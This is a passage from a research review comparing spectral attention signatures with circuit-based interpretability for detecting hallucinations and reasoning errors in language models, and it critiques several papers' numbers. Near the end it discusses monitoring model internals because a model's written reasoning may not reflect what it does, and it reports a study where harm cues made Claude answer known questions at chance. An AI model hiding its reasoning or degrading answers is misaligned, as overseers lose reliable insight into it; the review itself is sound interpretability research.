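The detector takes the k largest eigenvalues from every head in every layer, compresses them to 512 numbers and feeds these to a logistic regression classifier. Binkowski and colleagues tried values of k from 5 to 100 and kept the best. They trained the classifier on answers that GPT-4o-mini had judged right or wrong. Across three models and six question-answering datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.693 to 0.889. The highest score came from Llama-3.1-8B answering trivia questions, where a similar classifier using the eigenvalues of the attention matrix itself scored 0.843. Classifiers that used all layers did better than those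 limited to any single layer, which suggests that the signal is spread through the model.

These results support the predictive claim, but they offer little support for the bottleneck hypothesis. Two heads can give every token the same average attention by entirely different routes, one of them with a bottleneck and one without, and their eigenvalues will be identical if the tokens' attention to themselves also matches. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) objects that the method discards the routing between tokens for this reason. (It also objects that the eigenvalues depend on the length of the text, although Binkowski and colleagues average over later tokens specifically to prevent that.)

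Two of the method's designers have since changed the explanation. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) point out in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that the average attention a token receives is an existing measure called the sink score, so the eigenvalues in LapEigvals are sink scores minus self-attention. An attention sink is a token, often the marker at the start of the text, that attracts a large share of attention despite carrying little meaning. A classifier trained on the largest sink scores alone, without the subtraction, outperformed six earlier attention-based methods, including LapEigvals, in 23 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. The margins were often small, such as an AUROC of 0.789 against 0.787 for LapEigvals on one set of questions with Llama-3.1-8B.

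So the signal is still present without a graph, and is slightly stronger. The new explanation is that hallucination accompanies a shift in attention from the input as a whole to a few tokens, with the model relying more on what it learned in training. In the 2026 paper, Binkowski and colleagues call sink scores "a correlational signal" and propose testing whether manipulating the sinks reduces hallucination.

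### Four measures of attention and activations

Noël (2026) makes a more ambitious proposal in *Geometry of Reason*. He combines the symmetrised Laplacian, averaged over the heads of a layer, with the hidden activations. Each coordinate of the activations assigns one number to every token, so it can be treated as a signal on the graph.

The eigenvectors of the Laplacian act as frequencies for such signals. The larger an eigenvector's eigenvalue, the more it varies between strongly linked tokens. The energy eₘ at the m-th frequency is the squared length of the activations' projection onto the m-th eigenvector. Noël computes four measures at each layer and expects valid reasoning to shift each in a particular direction.

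| Measure | Calculation | Expected in valid proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Fiedler value | second-smallest eigenvalue, λ₂ | higher: the tokens are better connected |
| High-frequency energy ratio (HFER) | energy above the median frequency, divided by total energy | lower: linked tokens have similar activations |
| Smoothness | 1 − Σ λₘeₘ / (λ_max Σ eₘ) | higher: linked tokens have similar activations |
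| Spectral entropy | −Σ pₘ ln pₘ, where pₘ is the share of energy at frequency m | higher: energy is spread over more frequencies |

This spectral entropy measures how the activations' energy is distributed over the graph's frequencies, so it differs from the entropy computed from a covariance spectrum.

The three-token graph shows how HFER works. Suppose one coordinate of the activations has the values 2, 2 and −1 on the three tokens, and another has the same values in the order 2, −1 and 2.

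| Values on the three tokens | Energy at eigenvalues 0, 0.3 and 0.9 | HFER | Smoothness | Spectral entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, −1 | 3, 6, 0 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| 2, −1, 2 | 3, 1.5, 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 1.01 |

In the first row, the two strongly linked tokens have the same value, so none of the energy is at the highest frequency. In the second row, their values differ, and half of the energy is at the highest frequency. The Fiedler value is 0.3 in both rows because it depends only on the attention.

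Noël's classifier compares one measure at one layer with a threshold to decide whether a proof is valid. It has no trained weights, but choosing the measure, layer and threshold requires some labelled proofs, and he estimates that about 50 are enough. Accuracy falls to roughly 50% when a threshold chosen for one model is used on another.

### Results on formal and informal proofs

Noël used 454 proofs from MiniF2F, a collection of competition problems stated in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. People wrote the 154 valid proofs, and models wrote the 300 invalid ones. Seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters then read the finished proofs. As with Raimondi and colleagues' D-Score, the evidence therefore comes from models reading flawed text rather than writing it.

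Noël reports the separation as Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by their standard deviation. If both groups followed bell curves of the same width, a threshold halfway between them would classify about 95% of proofs correctly at d = 3.30, 85% at d = 2.09 and 65% at d = 0.78.

| Model | Measure with the largest reported effect | Size of d | Nested cross-validation accuracy | Accuracy on held-out test set |
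|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Fiedler value | 3.02 | 83.9% | 78.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HFER | 2.97 | 82.8% | 83.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HFER | 3.00 | 85.9% | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | spectral entropy | 2.93 | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HFER | 2.43 | 85.0% | 80.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | smoothness | 3.30 | 84.8% | 75.8% |
| Mistral-7B | smoothness | 2.09 | 83.9% | 73.6% |

In nested cross-validation, the researcher repeatedly sets aside part of the data, chooses the measure, layer and threshold using only the rest, and scores the result on the part set aside. This method gave accuracies of 82.8% to 85.9%, which are a fairer guide than the 85.9% to 95.6% that Noël obtained by tuning the threshold on all the proofs. They are still far above the 57% accuracy of always answering "invalid".

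Accuracy fell by eight points when the threshold was chosen from a few hundred other proofs. Noël attributes this gap to calibration and denies that it comes from overfitting. But for Llama-3.1-8B he also found that moving the threshold by 20% lowered accuracy by less than five points, so choosing it from other proofs should have lowered accuracy only slightly. The effect sizes also depend on labels that he revised after examining the classifier's disagreements with Lean, and they may partly reflect who wrote each proof.

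His best evidence that the measures respond to logic comes from a smaller experiment. He made 40 corrupted versions of valid human-written proofs by deleting steps or substituting wrong lemmas. In the last layer of Llama-3.2-1B, the average HFER rose from 0.331 for the valid proofs to 0.378 for the corrupted ones (d = 1.10). The effect is substantial but much smaller than those in the table.

The separation also shrinks as proofs get longer. Noël grouped the proofs by their number of tactics, the commands used to build a proof in Lean. For Llama-3.1-8B, d fell from 6.69 for proofs with one tactic to 1.31 for those with seven or more. The signature is thus strongest in the proofs with the least reasoning to go wrong, although Noël also reports, based on 12 olympiad problems, that it "appears more pronounced for complex reasoning".

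The signal was weaker still on informal mathematics. When Llama-3.2-1B processed 227 solutions written in ordinary language, the largest effect was d = 0.78, for the Fiedler value. The classifier was right 77.1% of the time, while always choosing the more common label would have been right 76.6%. It reached 68.4% on a balanced subset of 106 solutions, where guessing would reach 50%. Noël therefore limits his claims to formal proofs in Lean.

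### Choosing the best of sixteen proofs

Noël's most practical test used HFER to choose among a model's own attempts. Llama-3.1-8B generated 16 candidate proofs for each MiniF2F problem, and Noël used a score to select one. The test compared HFER with log-probability (how likely the text was under the model), token entropy (how uncertain the model was about each token) and an ensemble of log-probability and HFER.

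| Selection method | Selected proof correct | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.4% | not given |
| Log-probability | 29.8% | 0.979 |
| Token entropy | 30.4% | 0.971 |
| HFER | 34.2% | 0.962 |
| Log-probability and HFER together | 37.1% | 0.988 |

HFER selected more correct proofs than log-probability, even though log-probability had the higher AUROC. This can happen because AUROC compares right and wrong proofs across all problems, while selection takes only the top-scoring candidate for each problem. Suppose a right proof of an easy theorem scores 0.8 and a wrong proof of it scores 0.9, while three wrong proofs of a hard theorem score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The right proof outranks three of the four wrong ones, so the AUROC is 0.75, but selection still picks the wrong proof of the easy theorem.

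Noël's explanation is that log-probability misses fluent proofs that are structurally incoherent, and that HFER penalises them. The ensemble outperformed both of its parts, which fits this explanation because it suggests that HFER carries information the model's own confidence lacks. HFER also did better than log-probability with Phi-3.5-mini, selecting a correct proof 37.8% of the time compared with 31.2%. Noël's abstract describes HFER as matching 98% of the AUROC of a fully trained detector "with zero labels", but elsewhere the paper gives the AUROC of 0.962 as the figure with 50 labelled examples and 0.923 as the figure with none.

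### Must valid reasoning be connected and smooth?

Noël draws a general law from these results: "valid generation necessitates a connected attention graph". The intuition is that a proof step has to use the assumptions and results it depends on. If attention splits the tokens into weakly linked groups, information cannot easily pass between them, and the Fiedler value should be low. Smoothness is supposed to indicate that linked tokens have compatible representations. Noël uses these two ideas to explain why the best measure changed between tasks. An error in Lean tends to break the local pattern of the code, which raises HFER, while an error in informal reasoning can be grammatically fluent but disconnected from its premises, which lowers the Fiedler value.

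The law is trivial if taken literally, because attention gives every earlier token at least a tiny positive weight, so the attention graph of an invalid proof is connected too. The substantive claim must be that valid proofs are better connected. But the largest Fiedler effect, d = 3.02, is in the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B, where attention weights depend only on which tokens are in the text and their positions, because the model has not yet combined information from different tokens. The difference in that layer must therefore come from the surface of the text, so it cannot show that the model's reasoning was coherent.

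In Noël's detailed results, the direction of the smoothness effect differs between models, although he states that each effect has the same direction across all architectures. In layers 8 to 13 and 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, invalid proofs are smoother than valid ones, and the gap in standard deviations is about as large as the HFER gap elsewhere. In Phi-3.5-mini, valid proofs are much smoother. A classifier can use either pattern, but only the Phi-3.5-mini pattern fits the theory.

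Some of the smoothness values are also impossible. The sum Σ λₘeₘ cannot be negative or exceed λ_max Σ eₘ, so smoothness as defined must be between 0 and 1. Yet the average for invalid proofs is 1.005 in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B and −0.144 in one layer of Phi-3.5-mini. At least some of the values must come from a calculation other than the published one, and we don't know what it measures. The largest effect Noël reports for any model on the full set of proofs, 3.30, is for smoothness.

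Noël also proposes that a model's architecture determines which measure works best. Mistral-7B, unlike the other six models, uses sliding-window attention, in which each token can attend only to itself and the 4,095 tokens before it. He suggests that this moves the signal from HFER to smoothness. But he reports that proofs are typically under 1,000 tokens long, and at that length the window excludes nothing. Smoothness was also the best measure for Phi-3.5-mini, which has no such window.

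The paper's limitations section describes the method as a "correlation-based diagnostic" and leaves why the signature emerges for future work. That description fits the evidence better than the general law does. The abstract makes a stronger claim, based on an experiment that ablates attention heads.

### Fragmented attention in tool calls

If poor connection causes errors more generally, the same measures should detect failures outside mathematics. Noël (2026), in *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild*, applied them to tool calls, the instructions a model uses to operate other software. A hallucinated call might name a function that doesn't exist or supply a wrong value. Combining five measurements from different layers of Mistral-7B gave an AUROC of 0.900. For Llama-3.1-8B, Noël highlights a single smoothness threshold that caught 213 of 217 hallucinated calls (98.2%), and concludes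 that "the model's attention becomes noise when it errs". But only 23.6% of the calls it flagged were hallucinated, so it must have flagged about 900 of the 1,000 calls. Its AUROC was 0.541, close to guessing. The entropy result also has the opposite sign from the one for proofs.

*Does the Optimal Hallucination Detector for Agentic Tool Calls Depend on Model Scale?* (Noël, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more careful comparison on seven models with one to 14 billion parameters, in which similar prompts were never split between the training and test sets. A classifier trained on five spectral measures from every layer had AUROCs between 0.870 and 0.957, and one trained on hidden activations had AUROCs between 0.848 and 0.969. Combining their scores raised the AUROC by at most 0.004 over the better classifier, which suggests that attention and hidden activations reveal largely the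 same failures.

Noël and colleagues explain the result by saying that hallucinated calls fragment attention routing and lower the Fiedler value. If so, the fragmentation is slight, at least in Llama-3.1-8B, where the Fiedler values of individual layers had an average AUROC of 0.59 and the best layer reached 0.74. The strong results come from a classifier that combines many weak signals, as EigenTrack does with its 22 features.

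### Eigenvalues as energy levels

All of these detectors reduce the Laplacian's spectrum to a few numbers. Khazem (2026), in *Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning*, argues that this wastes information, and borrows tools from physics to describe the whole spectrum. His method, Free-Energy Signatures, treats the eigenvalues as the energy levels of a physical system. The basic quantity is the partition function,

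Z(β) = Σₖ exp(−βλₖ),

where β is a number the researcher varies. At β = 0 every eigenvalue contributes 1, so Z is the number of tokens. As β grows, the larger eigenvalues drop out, and Z increasingly reflects the ones near zero, which indicate weakly linked groups of tokens.

In the three-token example, the eigenvalues 0, 0.3 and 0.9 give Z = 1.23 at β = 5. In the better-connected version, where the third token gives 0.4 of its attention to each of the others, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.6 and 1.0, so Z falls to 1.06. Varying β shows the graph's connections at different scales, whereas the Fiedler value is a single number.

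Khazem computes three quantities at 20 values of β between 0.01 and 100: the free energy, F(β) = −ln Z(β) / β, and an entropy and a heat capacity that describe how the contributions to Z are distributed. He adds 30 measurements of the spacing between eigenvalues and feeds the resulting 90 numbers per layer, or 2,880 for a 32-layer model, to a logistic regression. Some of these numbers have little to do with connectivity. At β = 0.01, for example, Z is close to the number of tokens, so the free energy mostly reflects the length of the text.

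The method had a mean AUROC of 0.763 across six models and six benchmarks of factual questions and mathematics. Khazem compares it with eight other methods. He reran four of them on the same models and data, and took the figures for the other four from earlier papers, which had used different models and test conditions.

| Method | Mean AUROC | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Free-Energy Signatures | 0.763 | Khazem's experiments |
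| Noël's four measures | 0.739 | rerun |
| LapEigvals | 0.698 | rerun |
| ICR, a probe of hidden activations across layers | 0.682 | quoted |
| INSIDE | 0.680 | quoted |
| HSAD, a frequency analysis of hidden activations | 0.670 | quoted |
| Semantic entropy | 0.650 | quoted |
| Perplexity | 0.639 | rerun |
| Highest token probability | 0.530 | rerun |

The quoted figures can't show that attention is a better source than hidden activations, and Khazem does not claim that they do. Even the reruns may understate how well the older spectral methods perform. For LapEigvals, he describes taking ten eigenvalues per layer, but Binkowski and colleagues take ten from every head in every layer. For a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, their method would give 10,240 eigenvalues instead of 320. For Noël's measures, he describes projecting the final token's hidden activation onto the eigenvectors of each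 Laplacian. This isn't possible as stated, because the activation has one coordinate for each dimension of the model and the eigenvectors have one for each token. Noël uses the activations of all the tokens.

Khazem's lead of 0.024 over Noël's measures is also smaller than an inconsistency in his results. The appendix gives a mean AUROC of 0.798 for the same full method over the same 36 combinations of model and benchmark. A classifier trained only on Llama-3-8B reportedly averaged about 0.833 on five other models across the six benchmarks, which would be higher than the average for classifiers tested on the same model they were trained on. The advantage of describing the whole spectrum is plausible, but these numbers don't establish its size.

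The most distinctive evidence concerns the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues. The level-spacing ratio is the smaller of two adjacent gaps divided by the larger, averaged over all adjacent pairs of gaps. For example, the eigenvalues 1, 2, 4 and 4.5 have gaps of 1, 2 and 0.5, so the ratios are 0.5 and 0.25 and their average is 0.375. If the eigenvalues are random and independent, some land very close together and the average ratio is about 0.386. In a large symmetric matrix of random numbers, where every coordinate interacts with every other, eigenvalues are rarely very close together, so the gaps are more even and the average ratio is about 0.536.

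On HaluEval questions, Khazem found an average ratio of 0.52 for correct answers and 0.41 for hallucinated ones. He concludes that attention mixes information across the whole text when the model answers correctly, but breaks into weakly connected local structures when it hallucinates, so that information "cannot propagate far enough to recover from errors". On the two mathematics benchmarks, his related measure of distance from random-matrix behaviour shows the opposite pattern.

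The level-spacing ratio is a poor measure of how much information flows, because it doesn't depend on the overall size of the eigenvalues. If every link in an attention graph became a hundred times weaker, the Fiedler value would fall a hundredfold and tokens would exchange far less information, but the ratio would stay the same. A graph made of many nearly separate parts should have a low ratio, since the eigenvalues of separate parts don't affect one another, but a high ratio doesn't mean that the links are strong.

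Khazem also interprets randomness in the opposite way from EigenTrack. Ettori and colleagues treat resemblance to a random matrix as a sign that the model's activity has lost its structure, while Khazem treats it, on factual questions, as a sign that the model is working properly. The two findings are mathematically compatible because the first concerns how widely a covariance matrix's eigenvalues are spread and the second concerns the spacing between a Laplacian's eigenvalues. But "like random noise" is ambiguous as a diagnosis unless a researcher specifies which matrix and which property of its spectrum it describes.

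## The case for circuits, and where circuit accounts fall short

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in October 2024, to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they traced the mistake to particular parts of the model and changed the answer by changing those parts. A spectral detector might have flagged the answer without locating the fault in any part of the model.

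### From features to an attribution graph

Single neurons are poor units of explanation because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a transcoder, a second network that imitates Claude's feed-forward layers using 30 million artificial neurons called features. Very few features are active on any given text. Many respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas, and the researchers label each feature by reading texts that activate it.

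Substituting the features for the feed-forward layers produces a replacement model that only approximates Claude. For each prompt they study, Lindsey and colleagues add error nodes, which restore the part of Claude's activations that the features don't reproduce. They also copy Claude's attention weights for that prompt and hold them fixed.

An attribution graph shows how this corrected model computes one output token. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate outputs, and the weight of each link is the amount one node directly adds to another. If a feature with activation 3 feeds a second feature through a connection of strength 0.5, the link has a weight of 1.5. The full graph is too large to read, so the researchers remove the nodes and links that contribute little to the output and group related features by hand.

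The graph for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" has a path from Dallas features to Texas features, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". This path is only a hypothesis about Claude, because the graph describes the replacement model. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues intervened on Claude itself. When they inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

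### Why a familiar name can produce a false answer

Training a model to continue text encourages it to guess. Without chat formatting, Claude 3.5 Haiku continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", a plausible guess about someone it knew nothing about. Developers later train the model to decline such questions when it acts as an assistant. In a chat, Claude apologised that it could not find a record of Batkin. Lindsey and colleagues looked for the circuit behind this refusal, and then for the reason it failed on the Karpathy question.

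In the graph for the Batkin question, a group of "can't answer" features promotes the apology. Features that are active in any conversation with the assistant turn this group on, so refusal appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the refusal and also seem to be on by default, because a general feature for first names activates them.

A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan overrides both defaults. Features specific to Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" group. The features that promote "Basketball" then determine the output.

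Karpathy's name also activates several of the known-answer and known-entity features, though more weakly than Jordan's does. These features suppress the refusal even though Claude apparently cannot name one of his papers, and Claude instead gives a well-known paper from his field. When the researchers asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, none of the known-answer features was active and Claude declined to answer.

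| Question | Usual response | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | declines | activate known-answer and known-entity features | names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | "Basketball" | inhibit known-answer features | sometimes gives a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | "Basketball" | activate unknown-name features | no refusal |
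| Name a paper by Josh Batson | declines | activate known-answer features | hallucinates |
| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy | false title | strongly inhibit known-answer and known-entity features | eventually declines |

This account explains the error as well as detecting it. Claude lacked the answer for both Batson and Karpathy, but only Karpathy's name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal. A developer could respond by training the model on questions about famous people whose details it doesn't know. The last intervention also indicates that Claude would have declined to give this particular answer if the known-answer features had been much less active.

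The circuit explains why Claude answered instead of declining, but it explains less well why the answer was false. Claude has to suppress the refusal whenever it answers, rightly or wrongly, and inhibiting the known-answer features also disturbed the correct answer about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues infer from the wrong title, not from anything in the graph, that Claude answered falsely because it lacked the fact. The interventions also had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activations, and activating the unknown-name features did not make Claude refuse the Jordan question. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

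### Known and unknown entities in Gemma

Lindsey and colleagues built on an earlier study of many more names, *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which examined Google's Gemma 2 models with two and nine billion parameters. The study used sparse autoencoders, networks that reconstruct a layer's hidden activations as a sum of a few features, each with its own direction. Transcoders instead predict a layer's output.

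Ferrando and colleagues asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest. For each feature, they took the share of known entities that activated it and subtracted the share of unknown entities that did. A feature active on 90% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. To find general features, they ranked features by their worst score across the four entity types. The best "unknown" feature was active on invented titles such as "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", while the best "known" feature was active on the real titles.

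They then steered the models by adding a multiple αd of a feature's direction d to the hidden activation x. Steering the chat version of the smaller model with the unknown feature made it refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, whereas it had refused only some of them without steering. It also refused a question about a well-known basketball player. Steering with the known feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it did make the model hallucinate about an invented athlete called Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the nine-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

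These pushes were about twice as long as the activation vector, so they may have put the model into states it would never normally reach. In another experiment, which avoids that problem, Ferrando and colleagues edited the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown direction. Refusals fell sharply, which is good evidence that the model normally relies on the direction to refuse.

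They also found an intermediate step. In these models, early attention heads combine information from the parts of a name at its last token, and later heads copy facts about the entity from there to the position where the answer begins. The later heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown feature lowered this attention even for known names, so the feature seems to affect how the model retrieves facts as well as whether it refuses.

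Not every wrong answer involves an unfamiliar name, so Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that separate right from wrong answers when the model doesn't refuse. In an earlier Gemma chat model, one feature separated them with an AUROC of 0.732, measured before the first word of the answer. The same feature is active on ordinary text about undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire remains under investigation. Most of the spectral detectors' AUROCs for hallucination are higher, although the tests differ. But a researcher can check what this feature responds to by reading examples of text that activate it, which isn't possible with an eigenvalue.

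### Checking a reasoning step by its graph

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues used attribution graphs to detect reasoning errors in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025). They replaced the feed-forward layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with transcoders and built a graph for each step of the model's written reasoning. They kept the nodes and links that accounted for most of the influence on the output (80%, for example) and summarised them in a list of numbers, including the count of active features, the average and maximum activation, the density of the links and the uncertainty of the output. A classifier trained on steps labelled correct or incorrect then scored each list.

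| Task | Share of steps that are wrong | Best rival's AUROC | Graph-based AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| True/false expressions | 0.2% | 0.588 | 0.759 |
| Arithmetic expressions | 1.2% | 0.765 | 0.925 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics in words) | 6.6% | 0.626 | 0.702 |

The competing methods used the model's output probabilities, the path of its hidden activations from layer to layer, or classifiers trained on the average hidden activation. None used a spectral signature, so the results don't show that graphs contain more information about errors than spectra do. Even the arithmetic detector would be hard to use, because errors are rare. To catch 95% of the wrong steps, it has to flag 37% of the correct ones. In 1,000 steps, about 12 of which are wrong, it would catch about 11 errors and raise about 366 false alarms.

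As a detector, this method has the same weakness as a spectral one, since it only learns which summary numbers accompany failure. The graph's connections also matter less to its accuracy than the individual features do. On arithmetic, removing the measures of the connections lowered the AUROC from 0.925 to 0.909, while removing the statistics on individual features lowered it to 0.883.

A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 0.570 on GSM8K, and one trained on true/false expressions scored 0.444, worse than guessing. Zhao and colleagues infer that different kinds of reasoning fail in different ways. That may be true, but correct steps probably also look different between tasks, and that alone would make a classifier transfer badly. Compared with classifiers trained on each task alone, one trained on all three did almost as well on arithmetic, slightly better on GSM8K, and much worse on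 true/false expressions.

The graphs are more useful when researchers examine the individual features in them. In one case, Llama was evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It computed 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 instead of adding 7. The classifier flagged the step, and Zhao and colleagues traced the error to a highly active feature in the last layer, which they associated with multiplication. When they set the feature to zero and reran the step, the model added 7 to get 21, then multiplied by 7 to reach the correct answer, 147. In another case, they corrected an error by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

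Zhao and colleagues conclude that the structural signatures are "causally implicated in errors". The repair supports the narrower claim that one overactive feature contributed to one mistake. The researchers didn't directly change the graph's density or any of the other summary numbers, so those might still be by-products of the error. The graph was valuable because they used it to find a part they could change.

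Attribution graphs cannot explain why a model attended to the wrong tokens, since they take the attention weights as given. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied a failure of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote 129 two-choice questions that the model answered perfectly, then added a sentence to each suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer. Accuracy dropped to 48.1%, about what guessing would give. Features that detect harm interacted with a refusal feature to reduce certain heads' attention to the correct option. Suppressing that refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93%. The result is preliminary, but it covers a whole set of questions and shows that the model's wrong answers were not due to a lack of knowledge.

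### What the replacement model leaves out

All of these studies except the one on harmful intent report results for a few prompts or a narrow type of question, and the successes are not a random sample. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even then the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their account of the Karpathy example could be correct for that case but not explain most false citations.

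Error nodes are one reason for the low success rate. They make the replacement model match Claude on a given prompt by adding numbers that nobody can interpret. If a mistake arises mainly in that unexplained part, the graph will contain a large contribution from error nodes and little else of use. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much the sparse autoencoders of the time left out. Inserting one at a single layer usually made a language model predict text as badly as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying a circuit across several layers could make the loss worse. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, agreed that the loss was real but guessed that the tools could be useful anyway. The steering results partly support him, because a feature can control refusal even if its dictionary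 misses a great deal.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes doing without the second model. He argues that early researchers found neurons confusing because of flaws in the architecture of one old image network and in their own tools. In image models with better architectures, he finds that 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret, and he believes that most neurons in very large models are now understandable too. If so, circuit researchers could trace the original network directly, without error nodes. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis.

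### Scores that depend on the method of ablation

Researchers call a circuit faithful if it reproduces what the full model does. To measure this, they ablate everything outside the circuit and compare the outputs, but the result depends on what they put in place of the ablated parts. Suppose a component outside the circuit always outputs 5, and the circuit needs that constant to work. The circuit passes the test if researchers replace the component's output with its average, which is also 5, but fails if they replace it with zero.

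The same choice affects the scores of feature dictionaries. A common score is the share of the performance lost by ablating a layer that the dictionary recovers. Suppose the model's prediction error is 2.0 normally, 2.5 with the dictionary inserted, and 12 with the layer's output set to zero. The dictionary recovers 9.5 of the 10 points lost, or 95%. If the researcher instead replaces the layer's output with its average and the error rises only to 4, the same dictionary recovers 1.5 of 2 points, or 75%. Leo Gao, replying to Bushnaq, complained that comparing with zero "gives misleadingly big numbers".

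Interventions on the original model avoid some of this trouble, but their results also need careful interpretation. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibit a feature, they hold the activations before a chosen layer at set values. This guarantees that the direct effects on features before that layer match the graph's predictions, even if the graph describes Claude poorly. For this reason, they treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence. By that standard, the refusal on the Karpathy question is stronger evidence than the accompanying changes in other features.

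### Many circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit can pass every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using a network small enough to check every possible circuit. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, then whether only the second is, and accept either. Both methods give the same outputs through different intermediate steps, and a circuit explanation is supposed to establish which steps the network uses.

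In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, for more than 45,000 explanations in total.

Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps, even when they overwrote the values of those steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so the interventions did not settle which algorithm the network used.

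The problem grew with the size of the network. When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by searching for circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. But the number fell when one network had to compute several functions at once, up to four. A language model is far larger than these networks and computes far more functions, so we can't tell from these results whether it would have more explanations or fewer.

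Some of the 85 circuits might reflect real redundancy, but redundancy can't account for several incompatible interpretations of the same neurons. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) add in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that even causal methods can yield plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of emotional processing in a dead salmon. Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives.

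This objection is somewhat weaker against the known-entity account. Two research groups found similar mechanisms in different model families, using different kinds of feature dictionary, which would be surprising if each had picked arbitrarily from thousands of candidates. The account's main claim is also modest enough that it can be true even if many different algorithms are consistent with the rest of the network, since it holds only that certain features affect refusal.

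Circuit researchers can also reply that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control what the model does. Méloux and colleagues take this reply seriously, and note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different entities but make the same predictions. However, the reply weakens the argument for preferring circuits to spectral signatures. If usefulness is the standard, circuits have to be useful enough to justify the much greater effort they require, and a spectral detector that catches more errors could be the better tool even though it identifies no mechanism.

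### Hours for each answer, or a number for each token

Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained researcher can usually understand a graph in one to two hours when the method works, and sometimes spots the key mechanism within ten minutes. Checking the mechanism with interventions takes longer. If a quarter of prompts give a satisfying result, studying 100 hallucinations would produce about 25 explanations and take 25 to 50 hours of reading, plus the time spent on the other 75. Lindsey and colleagues say that starting a new research project for every behaviour would be much slower. Zhao and colleagues' detector needs no human reader, but they describe it as too computationally intensive for practical use as a verifier.

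| Method | Preparation | Work for each new answer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution graph | train a dictionary of features | one to two hours of expert reading, plus interventions |
| Graph-based verification | train a transcoder for each layer, and a classifier on labelled steps | build a graph for every reasoning step |
| Single "uncertainty" feature | train a dictionary for one layer, and choose a feature with labelled answers | compute one feature's activation |
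| Spectral signature | choose a threshold or train a classifier, usually with labelled answers | compute the eigenvalues of a small matrix at every token |

The leading industrial groups have partly moved away from complete circuit accounts. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team was turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had spent years trying to decompose models fully into interpretable components, but now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, along with descriptions of models at other levels of abstraction.

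Lindsey attributes the change to two needs that call for different tools, and doesn't present it as a defeat for circuits. One need is to find the root causes of misbehaviour after it happens, which justifies spending hours on a single case. The other is to monitor a model's internal activations, because its written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Monitoring has to cover every answer, so it needs a method that takes much less work than an attribution graph.

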